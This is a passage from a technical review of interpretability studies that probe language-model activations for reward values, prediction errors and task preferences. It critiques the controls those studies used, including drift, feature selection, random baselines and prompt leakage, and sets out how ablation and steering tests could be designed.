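*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes this as a problem of attribution, and cites a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz of a probe's cross-entropy, the usual loss when the target Y is a category:

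cross-entropy = H(Y) − I(Y; h) + probe error

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before observing the activation h. I(Y; h) is how much of that uncertainty h removes, and the probe error is the extra loss from using h imperfectly. When the activation stores all the rewards, it removes all the uncertainty about the value, so a good enough probe reaches a loss near zero. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, accordingly describes probing as a way to find where information is stored, after which researchers follow up with interventions.

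### Relative value in bandit tasks

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, made an early attempt to find values in a language model's activations, though most of their study concerns behaviour. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on five bandit tasks from psychology. All four models are now far behind the best ones.

One task had eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose from each pair 15 times, and after each choice the prompt showed what both machines had paid. A transfer test then offered all 28 possible pairs without feedback.

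Some of the new pairs show how the model stored the payouts. In one of them, the $18 machine was the better one in its original pair, and the $21 machine was the worse one in its own. A learner that remembers payouts will prefer the $21 machine, while one that remembers only how each machine compared with its partner will prefer the $18 machine, a mistake that people often make.

Hayes and colleagues used two prompts, one that listed the payouts neutrally and one that also compared them in words. Across all tasks and models, the comparisons raised average accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6 to 81.5 per cent but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1 to 73.4 per cent. In the task with the $15 to $36 machines, models given comparisons picked the machine with the higher relative value 92.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for a player who always maximised payouts. This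 bias towards relative value was significant in four of the five tasks when the prompt included comparisons and in two when it did not.

To model this, Hayes and colleagues changed what the delta rule learns from. Instead of the raw reward, it receives a subjective value:

v = (1 − ω)x_abs + ωx_rel

Here x_abs is the reward rescaled to the range of all rewards seen so far, and x_rel is the reward rescaled to the range on the current trial. With two machines, the higher payout on a trial always has an x_rel of 1 and the lower one an x_rel of 0. The weight ω sets how much x_rel counts. Its average estimate across tasks and models was 0.13 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with comparisons. If payouts range from $15 to $36, an ω of 0.13 gives the $18 and $21 machines almost the same value, about 0.25. An ω of 0.26 gives them values of about 0.37 and 0.21, so the learner prefers the $18 machine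 even though it pays less.

They compared eight versions of the learner: with or without relative value, one or two learning rates, and one or two inverse temperatures. Versions with relative value won more often in every task but one. Versions with two learning rates also did well, because the language models learned faster from outcomes that confirmed their expectations. With the neutral prompt, the learning rates averaged 0.48 for confirming outcomes and 0.17 for the others.

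To test activations, the researchers switched to Gemma 7B, a Google model pretrained but not tuned for chat. They ran it through the transfer test 100 times and recorded the final hidden layer at the last token before each choice. For each of the layer's 3,072 units, they fitted a regression that predicted the unit's activation from the differences in absolute value and in relative value between the machines on offer. A probe would do the reverse and predict the values from the activations.

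| Units that varied significantly with | Neutral prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value difference | 587 | 59 |
| Relative value difference | 117 | 2,199 |

The shift is large and matches the change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for a stored value than it appears from the counts. With comparisons, Gemma picked the machine with the higher relative value 91 per cent of the time, so a unit that only marked whether Gemma was about to pick the first or the second machine listed would also vary with relative value. The regressions did not include the choice itself, and including it could have separated the two. The criterion for significance was strict, but with 2,800 trials a unit could meet it with a correlation of only about 0.1.

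The two predictors also came from the machines' true average payouts, not from the fitted learner. They were the same in every run, whatever payouts Gemma had seen, so the test could not show whether the activations track a value as it changes with experience. Showing that would require training a probe on the fitted Q-values and testing it on new games, which no one seems to have done yet for bandit tasks. The closest later work uses other tasks or targets. Demircan and colleagues matched single features to Q-values, and *Represented but Not Used* (2026) decodes the values of actions in a grid and a simulated web shop, though the models did not reliably act on those values.

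### Expected success on reasoning problems

Xu and colleagues took their targets from a language model's success at maths and other reasoning problems, not from a reinforcement-learning model fitted to its choices. The state is the question plus whatever the language model has written so far, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the probability that the language model will reach the right answer if it continues from there.

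Xu and colleagues' value probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which reads the residual stream at a single block. They trained it by TD learning, which moves the probe's estimate at each token towards its estimate at the next token, and its final estimate towards the reward. TD learning is therefore how they trained the probe, not something they found in the language model. They preferred it to training the probe to predict the final reward directly, because a direct prediction could rely on fixed properties of the question. This advantage can make little difference in their main test, which reads the probe before the model has written anything, when only the question is available.

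The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen problem the model solves than to a randomly chosen one it fails. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over four small models and two sets of problems.

| Way of predicting success | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value probe after pruning | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole activation | 0.60 |
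| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

The probe scored highest on average, but question length in words scored nearly as high. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, length beat the probe on both sets, 0.77 to 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 to 0.63 on ARC, a science test. The comparison also used the probe's score at its best level of pruning, which gives the probe a small advantage. A more informative test would measure how much the probe improves a prediction that already uses length.

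Part of the value probe's lead over the linear probe may come from its hidden layer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which also predicts success before the model answers, found that a nonlinear probe added little or nothing under standard decoding, but raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.76 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B at high effort.

Xu and colleagues pruned the probe's inputs to show that the information sits in a few places. They ranked the inputs by the total size of the weights leading from them, then removed the lowest-ranked. The AUC hardly fell even when less than 1 per cent of the coordinates remained. They call the remaining coordinates "value neurons", though each is a coordinate of the residual stream rather than a unit with a single known role. A few coordinates are therefore enough for this level of prediction, but the others may also contain the information. Testing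 that would require training a new probe on the removed coordinates.

The method tends to select the same coordinates in related models. Qwen-2.5-7B and a version trained further by reinforcement learning share about 44 per cent of their top 1 per cent of coordinates, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. The value signal may have a stable location, or the method may favour coordinates with unusually large activations. The researchers mention the second possibility as a confound when discussing what happens if they set these coordinates to zero.

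### Errors estimated from rollouts

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to read out prediction errors. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from every paragraph break. The share of these completions, or rollouts, that are correct estimates the value at that point. The TD error is the change in value from one break to the next, with almost no discounting. If 3 of 10 rollouts succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the error for that paragraph is about 0.5.

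The probe predicts this error from the average activation over the paragraph's tokens. Xu and colleagues call the coordinates it relies on "dopamine neurons". The probe's performance again stayed about the same when they pruned most of its inputs. In examples they plotted, one coordinate peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

They trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. Dropping small errors makes sense because they could be sampling noise. With 10 rollouts at each break, noise alone would produce errors with a standard deviation of about 0.22 if the true success rate were one half throughout. But the filter also makes the task easier, because it leaves only clear gains and clear losses.

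Even so, the probe's predictions correlate only modestly with the estimated errors. For Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, the rank correlation, averaged over all layers, was 0.28 at the threshold of 0.3. It was 0.15 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.27 at 0.2 and 0.19 at 0.4. The best layers must do better than these averages, but these results don't show that the probe follows the error closely from paragraph to paragraph.

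The probe is still useful in practice. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidates for each next step and keep the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 per cent, against 66.1 per cent when candidates were picked at random and 67.3 per cent when they were picked by the model's own estimate of whether they were right. A probe trained on MATH500 also helped on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, which suggests it detects something general about good and bad steps. It is harder to say whether that is a prediction error, since a signal that a step looks wrong would help just as much without any record of what the model had expected.

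Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for expected success without using rollouts. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1. Once the player has worked out the rule, the paragraph meets the rule at a particular token. The researchers subtracted Qwen3-8B's average activation before that token from the average after it to get a single direction. On held-out rules, this direction separated the tokens before and after with an AUC above 0.95.

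Tokens after the crucial one also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that encoded only position could score well on that test. The results on other tasks are more convincing. On competition maths problems, activations along the direction were higher when the model was confident and fell when it began to correct itself. Steering towards high value made the model correct itself less often, and steering the other way made it do so more often.

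### Preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied value in the sense of what a model prefers to do. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let the model choose which one to complete. The pool held 6,000 tasks, some of them harmful requests. An earlier account of the study, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula that turns the choices into a utility μ for each task:

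P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utility each win half the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins 84 per cent of the time. As with the Q-learning model, the researchers fit the utilities by maximum likelihood. But these utilities do not change with experience, so there are no prediction errors to look for.

The probe is linear and reads the activation at the end of a prompt that contains only one task, so the prompt includes no comparison. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with utilities from a separate round of choices at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

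A probe could predict a model's preferences by recognising the kind of task, if the model likes most maths problems and dislikes most harmful requests. Probes did worse when trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which captures the content of a task but not Gemma's or Qwen's attitude to it. In the earlier account, a simpler text model reached only 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. But a probe on the pretrained version of Gemma, before the training that shapes the assistant's preferences, reached 0.63. Some of the signal therefore probably comes from properties of tasks that only correlate with being preferred.

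Changing the preference while keeping the task the same gives better evidence. When the prompt said that the model loved or hated a subject such as cheese, the change in the probe's score for tasks about that subject correlated at 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated type of task, such as a maths problem about cheese.

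Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to play an evil character. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below harmless ones on the same topics for the normal assistant, but 1.2 points above them for the evil character. The probe on the text-embedding model still scored the harmful tasks lower for the evil character. The shared signal is limited, however, since the assistant's probe correlated at only 0.24 with the evil character's utilities across all tasks. That is well above the −0.15 correlation between the assistant's and the evil character's utilities, but it accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. The probes did not transfer between the normal Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

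The researchers then steered the model by adding the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. In the earlier account, the effect was weak but statistically significant. On pairs where Gemma had no firm preference, steering changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 per cent, while random directions had no clear effect. The effect was far stronger in the later paper, where steering at layer 23 moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.01 to 0.99, even when one task was harmful and the other was not.

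The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier experiment used a direction from layer 31, close to where the probe predicts the preference best, but steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26.

The same methods had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences even better than Gemma's. This result supports the warning in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) against using decodability to justify claims about control. Qwen may still use the information. Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently in Qwen because it sends each token through only some of its parts.

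Jiang and colleagues found another reason to distinguish between different meanings of value. Steering Qwen3-8B along their direction at the tokens of an option in the user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. Their direction seems to reflect how well the model's own attempt is going, whereas the direction in Gemma reflects how much the model favours a task.

### What each target would show

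| Target | Source | What successful decoding shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-values and errors, as in Demircan and colleagues | A learning model fitted to choices in a game | The activations carry what that learner would compute from the same history |
| Success rates and their changes, as in Xu and colleagues | Repeated completions by the model | The activations help predict how well the model will do |
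| Utilities, as in Gilg and colleagues | Choices between pairs of tasks | The activations help predict what the model will choose |

These targets can differ widely, even in a two-armed bandit. Suppose the first arm has paid 1, 0 and 1, and the model has not tried the second. A fitted learner with a learning rate of 0.5 gives the first arm a value of 0.625. For a rollout target, the researcher would let the model play on many times from this point and average the rewards. If the model soon discovers that the second arm pays nine times out of ten, that average could approach 0.9. For a utility, the researcher would record how often the model picks the first arm over the second. If the model picked the first arm out of habit, that arm would have a high utility even if it paid badly.

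Sometimes a linear probe can't distinguish one target from another. If choices follow the softmax rule exactly, the log-odds of picking one arm over another equal β times the difference in their Q-values, so any linear probe that decodes the difference in value decodes the preference just as well. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* describes the same problem for one of its test processes, where beliefs about the hidden state and predictions of the next token are linearly equivalent. An experimenter has to design the task so that the targets are not linearly equivalent, for instance by giving the model a habit that conflicts with the rewards.

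The sources also rest on different assumptions. Rollouts measure the model's actual success, so using them requires no theory of how the model learns. But decoding them gives little evidence about learning, because the success rate can change from one paragraph to the next whether or not the network ever formed an expectation. Using utilities requires only that preferences fit on a single scale, and it doesn't involve learning. Decoding the fitted learner's errors tests most directly whether a network learns from prediction errors, but the test depends on the fitted rule describing the model's behaviour well, which was only partly true of Llama in the two-step task.

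## How decoding can succeed when the model does not compute the variable

A probe or a feature can closely match the fitted prediction errors even if the network never computes a prediction error. The match can come from simple algebra, slow changes over a game, a search through many features, or a prompt that already contains the answer. Most of the checks for these problems are easy to run, because researchers can have the language model play as many extra games as they want.

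### Reading the error from reward and value

The prediction error is the reward minus the value. Suppose one linear probe reads the last reward r from the activation h with weights w₁, and another reads the value V with weights w₂. Leaving out the constants, a third probe can then read the error:

(w₁ − w₂)·h = w₁·h − w₂·h ≈ r − V = δ

A network might store the last reward because it is a recent word in the prompt, and the value because it helps to choose an arm, without ever subtracting one from the other. A linear probe can then do the subtraction itself and decode the prediction error. If linear probes can already decode both the reward and the value, decoding the error as well adds no new information. The same is true of the TD error if the value of the next state can also be decoded.

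In some tasks the reward alone is enough. Take a single arm whose rewards are independent from trial to trial and have variance σ², and a learner that has played for so long that its starting value no longer matters. Under the delta rule, its value is a weighted sum of past rewards:

V(t) = α r(t−1) + α(1−α) r(t−2) + α(1−α)² r(t−3) + …

The variances of independent terms add up, which gives a geometric series:

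Var(V) = α²σ² [1 + (1−α)² + (1−α)⁴ + …] = σ² α / (2 − α)

V(t) contains only earlier rewards, so it is independent of r(t). The variance of the error is therefore the sum of the two variances, and its covariance with the reward is just σ²:

Var(δ) = σ² + σ² α / (2 − α) = 2σ² / (2 − α)

corr(r, δ) = σ² / (σ √Var(δ)) = √(1 − α/2)

The reward correlates with the prediction error at 0.97 when the learning rate is 0.1, at 0.87 when it is 0.5, and at 0.71 even when it is 1 and the value is just the previous reward. Wilson and Niv reach the same result from a more general formula by letting one of two learning rates approach zero, since the errors of a learner that never updates equal the reward minus a constant.

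At a learning rate of 0.1, the value accounts for the remaining 5 per cent of the variation in the errors. A noisy feature that correlates at 0.60 with the last reward and is unrelated to the value would therefore correlate at 0.58 with the prediction error.

To check a single feature, a researcher can regress its activation on reward and value as separate predictors. A feature for the prediction error δ should rise with the reward and fall by the same amount with the value, while a feature for the reward should not change with the value. Wilson and Niv recommend a similar test for brain signals, requiring a significant correlation with every component of the error. The test is not useful for a probe trained on δ, because training gives the probe's output this same dependence on reward and value even if the model does not compute δ.

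The choice of task can also help distinguish the prediction error from the reward. Suppose a learner already knows the average payouts of several arms and meets the arms in random order. If these averages have twice the standard deviation of the payouts within each arm, the correlation between reward and error is only 0.45. The two-step task also helps because the first choice never earns points, so its error depends only on values. But Demircan and colleagues averaged the errors over four transitions, which mixes first and second choices, and they report no regression with reward and value as separate predictors.

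### Slow drift

Two slowly changing signals will often correlate by chance. Over 200 trials, each might rise once and fall once, and there is close to an even chance that they rise together. An ordinary significance test treats the 200 trials as independent observations, when in effect there may be only a handful.

Values change slowly because each prediction error moves them by only a fraction of its size. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that this slow change had misled neuroscientists who reported neurons in the striatum that represent action values. They simulated a learner that chose between two actions in sessions of about 174 trials, with reward probabilities that changed in blocks. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and were unrelated to the task.

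The standard method selects neurons whose firing correlates significantly with the fitted value of exactly one action. It selected 42 per cent of the random neurons, when just under 10 per cent would be expected by chance. It selected the same share of simulated neurons that did follow a value, so it could not distinguish the two groups.

Real neurons from unrelated experiments also produced false matches. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with values from simulated games that the animals had never played. The method classified 36 per cent of the motor cortex neurons and 23 per cent of the auditory cortex neurons as action-value neurons. When they doubled the number of blocks, the share of false matches stayed the same. For random walks, theory predicts that this share grows with the number of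 trials, because the threshold for significance falls.

To correct for this, they compare each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and from other sessions. A neuron that follows the values should match its own session best, while a drifting neuron should match any session about equally well. In simulations, the test classified 29 per cent of the true value neurons and only the expected 10 per cent of the random ones as value neurons. When the researchers applied it to published recordings from rats' basal ganglia, brain regions that include the striatum, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent.

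They also described a second problem, which does not depend on drift. A neuron may follow the probability of choosing an action, which correlates with the values of both actions. Because firing is noisy, the neuron's correlation is often significant for only one of the values, and the neuron is then misclassified as a value neuron. This happened to 38 per cent of simulated neurons that followed the choice probabilities of a learner with no values. Adding the choice itself to the regression reduced this only to 36 per cent.

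Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a new analysis of their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They first simulated unrelated neurons that drifted as much as the recorded ones. The ordinary regression flagged just over 10 per cent of these, against an expected 5 per cent. This excess was much smaller than with Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's random walks.

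Under most of the stricter tests, action-value signals in the rat recordings stayed above chance in every region except one part of the striatum. When the test compared each session with other sessions, they stayed above chance in several regions, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison can be too strict for tasks with blocks. The better option changed sides at each new block, so values in different sessions rose and fell together, and even a true value neuron would match the values from other sessions fairly well. Shin and colleagues also found that many of the value neurons followed the sum of the two values, which a neuron that encodes choice probability should not do.

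The exchange leaves a good case for value signals in the brain, but it shows that the standard test could not have established them. Studies of language models are open to the same error, because a model's activations depend heavily on earlier tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that the activations at earlier tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. Any activation that tracks the length of a bandit prompt, or the mix of words so far, will drift over the game as a value does.

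Prediction errors are normally less affected by this problem because they change sharply from trial to trial, but the Llama study averages them, which makes them smoother. Each average of four independent errors shares three of them with the next, so neighbouring averages correlate at 0.75. The average over the entire history in the grid task changes even more slowly.

Drift alone probably does not explain the result. The values of an agent trained on random rewards also change gradually, yet the features in the grid matched them less well than they matched the true Q-values. This comparison does not rule out drift, though, because that agent's values may follow a different trend over the game.

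### What a match says about the learning rate

A wrong learning rate hardly matters in a search for the signal because the series for different rates are so similar. For a fixed distribution of rewards and many trials, Wilson and Niv derived how strongly the series from two rates, α₁ and α₂, correlate:

corr(V₁, V₂) = √(α₁α₂(2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / (α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)

corr(δ₁, δ₂) = (α₁ + α₂) √((2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)) / [2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)]

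The formulas give these results for a learner with a rate of 0.1:

| Compared with a rate of | Correlation of values | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The prediction errors depend less on the learning rate than the values do, and errors computed with any two rates correlate at 0.71 or more. A feature that matches the errors of a slow learner will therefore also match those of a fast one.

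When the payouts drift, the pattern can reverse. One of the two imaging studies that Wilson and Niv reanalysed had four options whose average payouts changed over time. In that study, the learning rate they assumed affected the results for prediction errors more than the results for values. The signal in one region of the frontal cortex appeared to represent prediction errors if they assumed a low rate, and values if they assumed a high one. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* builds on their framework and argues that the fit does matter in computational psychiatry, which uses such models to study mental disorders.

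The brain data could reveal the learning rate only if the signal was strong enough relative to the noise. In one of the two datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.4, and the best and worst learning rates explained most people's data about equally well. In the other, the ratio was 11, and the estimated learning rate averaged 0.36.

A language model's activations have no measurement noise, but a feature can still vary for reasons unrelated to the prediction errors. If a feature correlates with the errors at 0.58, the part of it that follows them is about 0.7 times as large as the rest, a ratio much closer to that of the weaker dataset. The larger number of trials makes up for some of this. A researcher could compute the correlation on new games for a range of learning rates and see where it peaks. A peak at the rate that best explains the choices would be some evidence that the feature and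 the choices come from the same process.

### Choosing the best of many features

The best match in the Llama study came from roughly 2,000 candidate features, because only a few dozen per block varied. With n independent observations, the correlations between unrelated features and the variable have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the largest of 2,000 such correlations is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above zero.

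Across 6,000 independent choices, the best correlation produced by chance would be about 0.04. Chance would produce a correlation of 0.58 only if the choices carried no more information than about 30 independent ones. It seems unlikely that they carried so little, because Llama played 100 separate games.

A more serious possibility is that the errors follow a similar pattern in every game. If they are always large at the start and then shrink, any feature that fades as the prompt gets longer will match them, and playing more games would not weaken the match. The versions of the game with a sudden change partway through reduce this problem, but the change could create a shared pattern of its own if it always comes at a similar point.

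A researcher can correct for selection by choosing the feature, the block and the averaging window on one set of games and reporting the correlation on another. The data must be split by game because neighbouring choices in the same game resemble each other. Ideally, the autoencoder should not have been trained on the second set either. Testing on separate games removes the advantage that the selected feature got from luck, but a pattern common to all games would appear in both sets, so it needs a different check.

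Researchers can test whether a correlation comes from patterns common to all games by permuting whole games. They pair the activations from each game with the errors from another, repeat the entire search over blocks and features, and record the best correlation. Doing this a thousand times shows how well the search can match activations to errors from a different game. If the best correlation is usually around 0.55, a result of 0.58 with the correct pairing mostly reflects what the games have in common. If it is usually around 0.1, the feature follows the particular rewards of its own game.

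This is Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's session test with the selection step included, so Shin and colleagues' objection also applies. Errors from another game with the same payouts will resemble the right ones because the payouts match. Researchers studying a language model can easily avoid this by giving every game different payouts and change points. Demircan and colleagues describe neither check, although a gradual trend would not produce the jumps they plotted in individual games.

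### Structure supplied by the probe or the autoencoder

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a probe is trained on random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones, its success is better evidence of the probe's ability to learn labels than of what the network represents.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the representations of π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The probes predicted how much of a task remained. Even large nonlinear probes did far better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so memorisation could not explain the result.

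Shuffled labels are too weak a control for values, because shuffling also destroys their slow changes. A better control would be a series that changes in the same way but is based on the wrong rewards, such as the values from another game. The random-reward agent in the Llama study comes close to this.

As a different kind of control, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe, with the same design as their value probe, to predict the next token. They selected each probe's most important coordinates by the same method. The two selections overlapped by 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance, so the method does not pick the same coordinates regardless of the target. This does not settle the doubt about large activations, and a probe trained on other completions might select different coordinates.

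Another baseline replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from the trained models on standard measures of reconstruction and interpretability. High scores on these measures therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned to compute.

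A probe can decode a variable well from a random network because the network still passes on much of the information in its input. Each token starts with its own vector, and random attention adds a blend of the earlier tokens' vectors. In a game with one arm, that blend would include the past rewards, and a linear probe could use it to estimate how often each reward had occurred. Those frequencies give the average past reward, which is a fair estimate of the arm's value. With two arms, the network would also have to link each reward to the right arm, which is harder with a random blend. An untrained network would therefore be a useful baseline for any claim that training produced a value signal.

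Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the robot models with PaliGemma, the vision-language model they were built from. A probe could read some information about progress in PaliGemma, but the robot models carried more, which suggests that training on robot data strengthened the signal.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines. Their features may also differ between training runs, because training starts from random weights and many sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. A second run might split a signal between two features or merge it with something else. To check this, a researcher can train several autoencoders on the same block and see whether a feature with a similar direction and correlation appears each time. Demircan and colleagues describe one autoencoder per block for each task.

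The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. In the two-step task, each autoencoder was trained only on versions of the same game, some with sudden changes. Such an autoencoder is likely to devote features to changes in the points or the fruit, because these are among the main things that vary. Finding one of these features is therefore weaker evidence about Llama than finding it with an autoencoder trained on ordinary text. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on task-specific autoencoders is a limitation.

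A plain linear probe would provide a useful comparison. If a probe scored 0.9 at decoding the errors in new games while the best feature reached 0.58, the autoencoder would have isolated only part of the signal. If the probe did no better than the feature, the autoencoder would have lost none of the signal, but a simpler method could have found it too. Demircan and colleagues chose autoencoders partly to avoid testing thousands of activation coordinates one by one, and they report no error probe.

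Autoencoders can also obscure a signal that is present. Their training loss adds up separate terms for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that features at different times are independent and that about the same number are active throughout. But they found that activations take up more dimensions as the text goes on. When an autoencoder cannot turn on enough features to describe the activations, it divides a smooth range into pieces and uses different features for neighbouring points.

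Suppose a value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an autoencoder represents each quarter of that range with a separate feature, which is active only in that quarter and rises from zero within it. The best of the four features would correlate with the value at 0.69, even though together they recover it exactly. A modest correlation with the best single feature is therefore little evidence that the signal is weak.

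Lubana and colleagues propose a method that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. This suits slow variables better, but using it to search for prediction errors would require care, because the new part is itself the activation minus its predicted value. It could therefore match the fitted model's prediction error, δ, even if the language model does not compute δ.

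### Answers already in the prompt

A probe may also succeed because the prompt states the answer. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring pain, and in others choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They then tested whether the activations distinguished pain from pleasure, a distinction they call valence.

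A linear classifier on the last token's activations separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly after the first block. The obvious explanation for such early separation is that the activations reflect the word "pain" or "pleasure". Bianco and Shiller tested this by training a classifier on word counts alone. It had an AUC of 0.259, or 0.741 with its predictions reversed, and they conclude that the wording accounts for a substantial part of the signal.

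That baseline probably understates how well the words alone distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The prompts differ in the word "pain" or "pleasure", so a classifier that counts words should separate them perfectly. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that something went wrong with the baseline, not that the activations contain more information than the words.

The probe's score is also weak evidence, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored it on the same prompts. Their templates use ten numerical and eight verbal levels of intensity for each feeling, which produces only 36 different texts, far too few to test a classifier with thousands of weights. Bianco and Shiller say their probes show only what is linearly accessible in this set of prompts. They also tested interventions, which do not depend on the probes' scores.

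Bandit prompts have the same problem, since they state every reward. A researcher can get around it by reordering the rewards, which can change the value without changing the word counts. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the rewards 1, 0, 0 give a value of 0.125, while 0, 0, 1 gives 0.5. A probe that distinguishes these two sequences must use the order, but it could still be using only the last reward. Comparing 1, 0, 0 with 0, 1, 0 would test this, because both end in 0 but their values are 0.125 and 0.25.

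Bhardwaj and colleagues call a quantity weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new examples like those in the probe's training data. They call it strongly decodable if the same probe still gives the right answer after a change to the inputs the quantity depends on.

Their first probe for task progress shows that a variable can be decoded accurately even when the model may not compute it. The probe predicted the remaining share of a task with an R² of 0.95, meaning it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. The researchers then changed the object in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. A robot moving the pear is making no progress with the apple, but the probe's output hardly changed. It had probably learned to judge from the images how far along the movement was, regardless of the instruction.

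They then trained a second probe on data that included changed instructions, which they labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. The fall came partly from moving to a later layer, where progress was harder to read, and partly from the labels, which were only a rough guess. The second probe also provides weaker evidence than their definition requires, because it was tested on the same kind of change it had trained on.

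*Represented but Not Used* comes closer to a test of this kind in a language model. In its grid task, the prompt gives the positions of the agent and the goal, so a probe could rank the moves by distance alone. The study therefore looked at cases where a known obstacle forces a detour and ranking moves by open-grid distance gives the wrong answer. The probe still ranked the moves correctly, which suggests that the activations combine the goal with the obstacles. In the simulated web shop, the baseline ranked products by how well their words matched the shopping instruction, and it already performed well.

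### Checks in the main studies

The table covers checks on whether a decoded signal could be accidental or come from something simpler.

| Study | Checks made | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues | Myopic, random-reward and look-up learners; sudden changes in the game; two other language models | Feature selection on separate games; permutation of whole runs; untrained network; repeated autoencoder training; reward and value as separate predictors |
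| Hayes and colleagues | Prompts with and without comparisons; strict threshold for significance | The choice as a predictor; values that change with experience |
| Xu and colleagues | Question length; other datasets and related models; a probe for the next token | Stability of the selected coordinates; effect of large activations; small errors, which the error probe left out |
| Jiang and colleagues | New rules; competition maths problems | Position in the paragraph, in the main test |
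| Gilg and colleagues | New topics; a text-embedding model; preferences changed through the prompt | Full separation of preference from the kind of task |
| *Represented but Not Used* | New maps; distance and word-matching baselines; detours | Shuffled labels; untrained network |
| Bianco and Shiller | Word counts | New prompts; wording that does not reveal the valence |

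## Ablating and steering the candidate features

Better controls can strengthen the evidence that a feature tracks the fitted prediction error, but only an intervention can show that the feature affects choices. Demircan and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all set parts of a network's activations to zero, and in most cases the network then did worse at its task. Many kinds of damage can lower a score, so a lower score alone doesn't show that those activations encoded a prediction error. Changing a real prediction error would alter later choices in a specific way that researchers can calculate in advance.

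### The effect of changing one error

If a researcher adds Δ to the prediction error after one outcome and changes nothing else in the game, the chosen action's value rises by an extra αΔ under the delta rule. Under softmax, its log-odds against any other action therefore rise by αβΔ. With α = 0.1, β = 3 and Δ = 1, the shift is 0.3, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 57 per cent.

The shift then fades. The delta rule can also be written as Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr. If the edited and unedited learners go on to receive the same rewards, the term αr is the same for both, and each further outcome of the action shrinks the difference between their values by a factor of 1 − α. After n further outcomes:

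shift in log-odds = αβΔ(1 − α)ⁿ

In the example, the shift is 0.27 after one more outcome and 0.10 after ten. Outcomes of other actions do not change it. A negative Δ should lower the log-odds by the same amount, and doubling Δ should double the shift.

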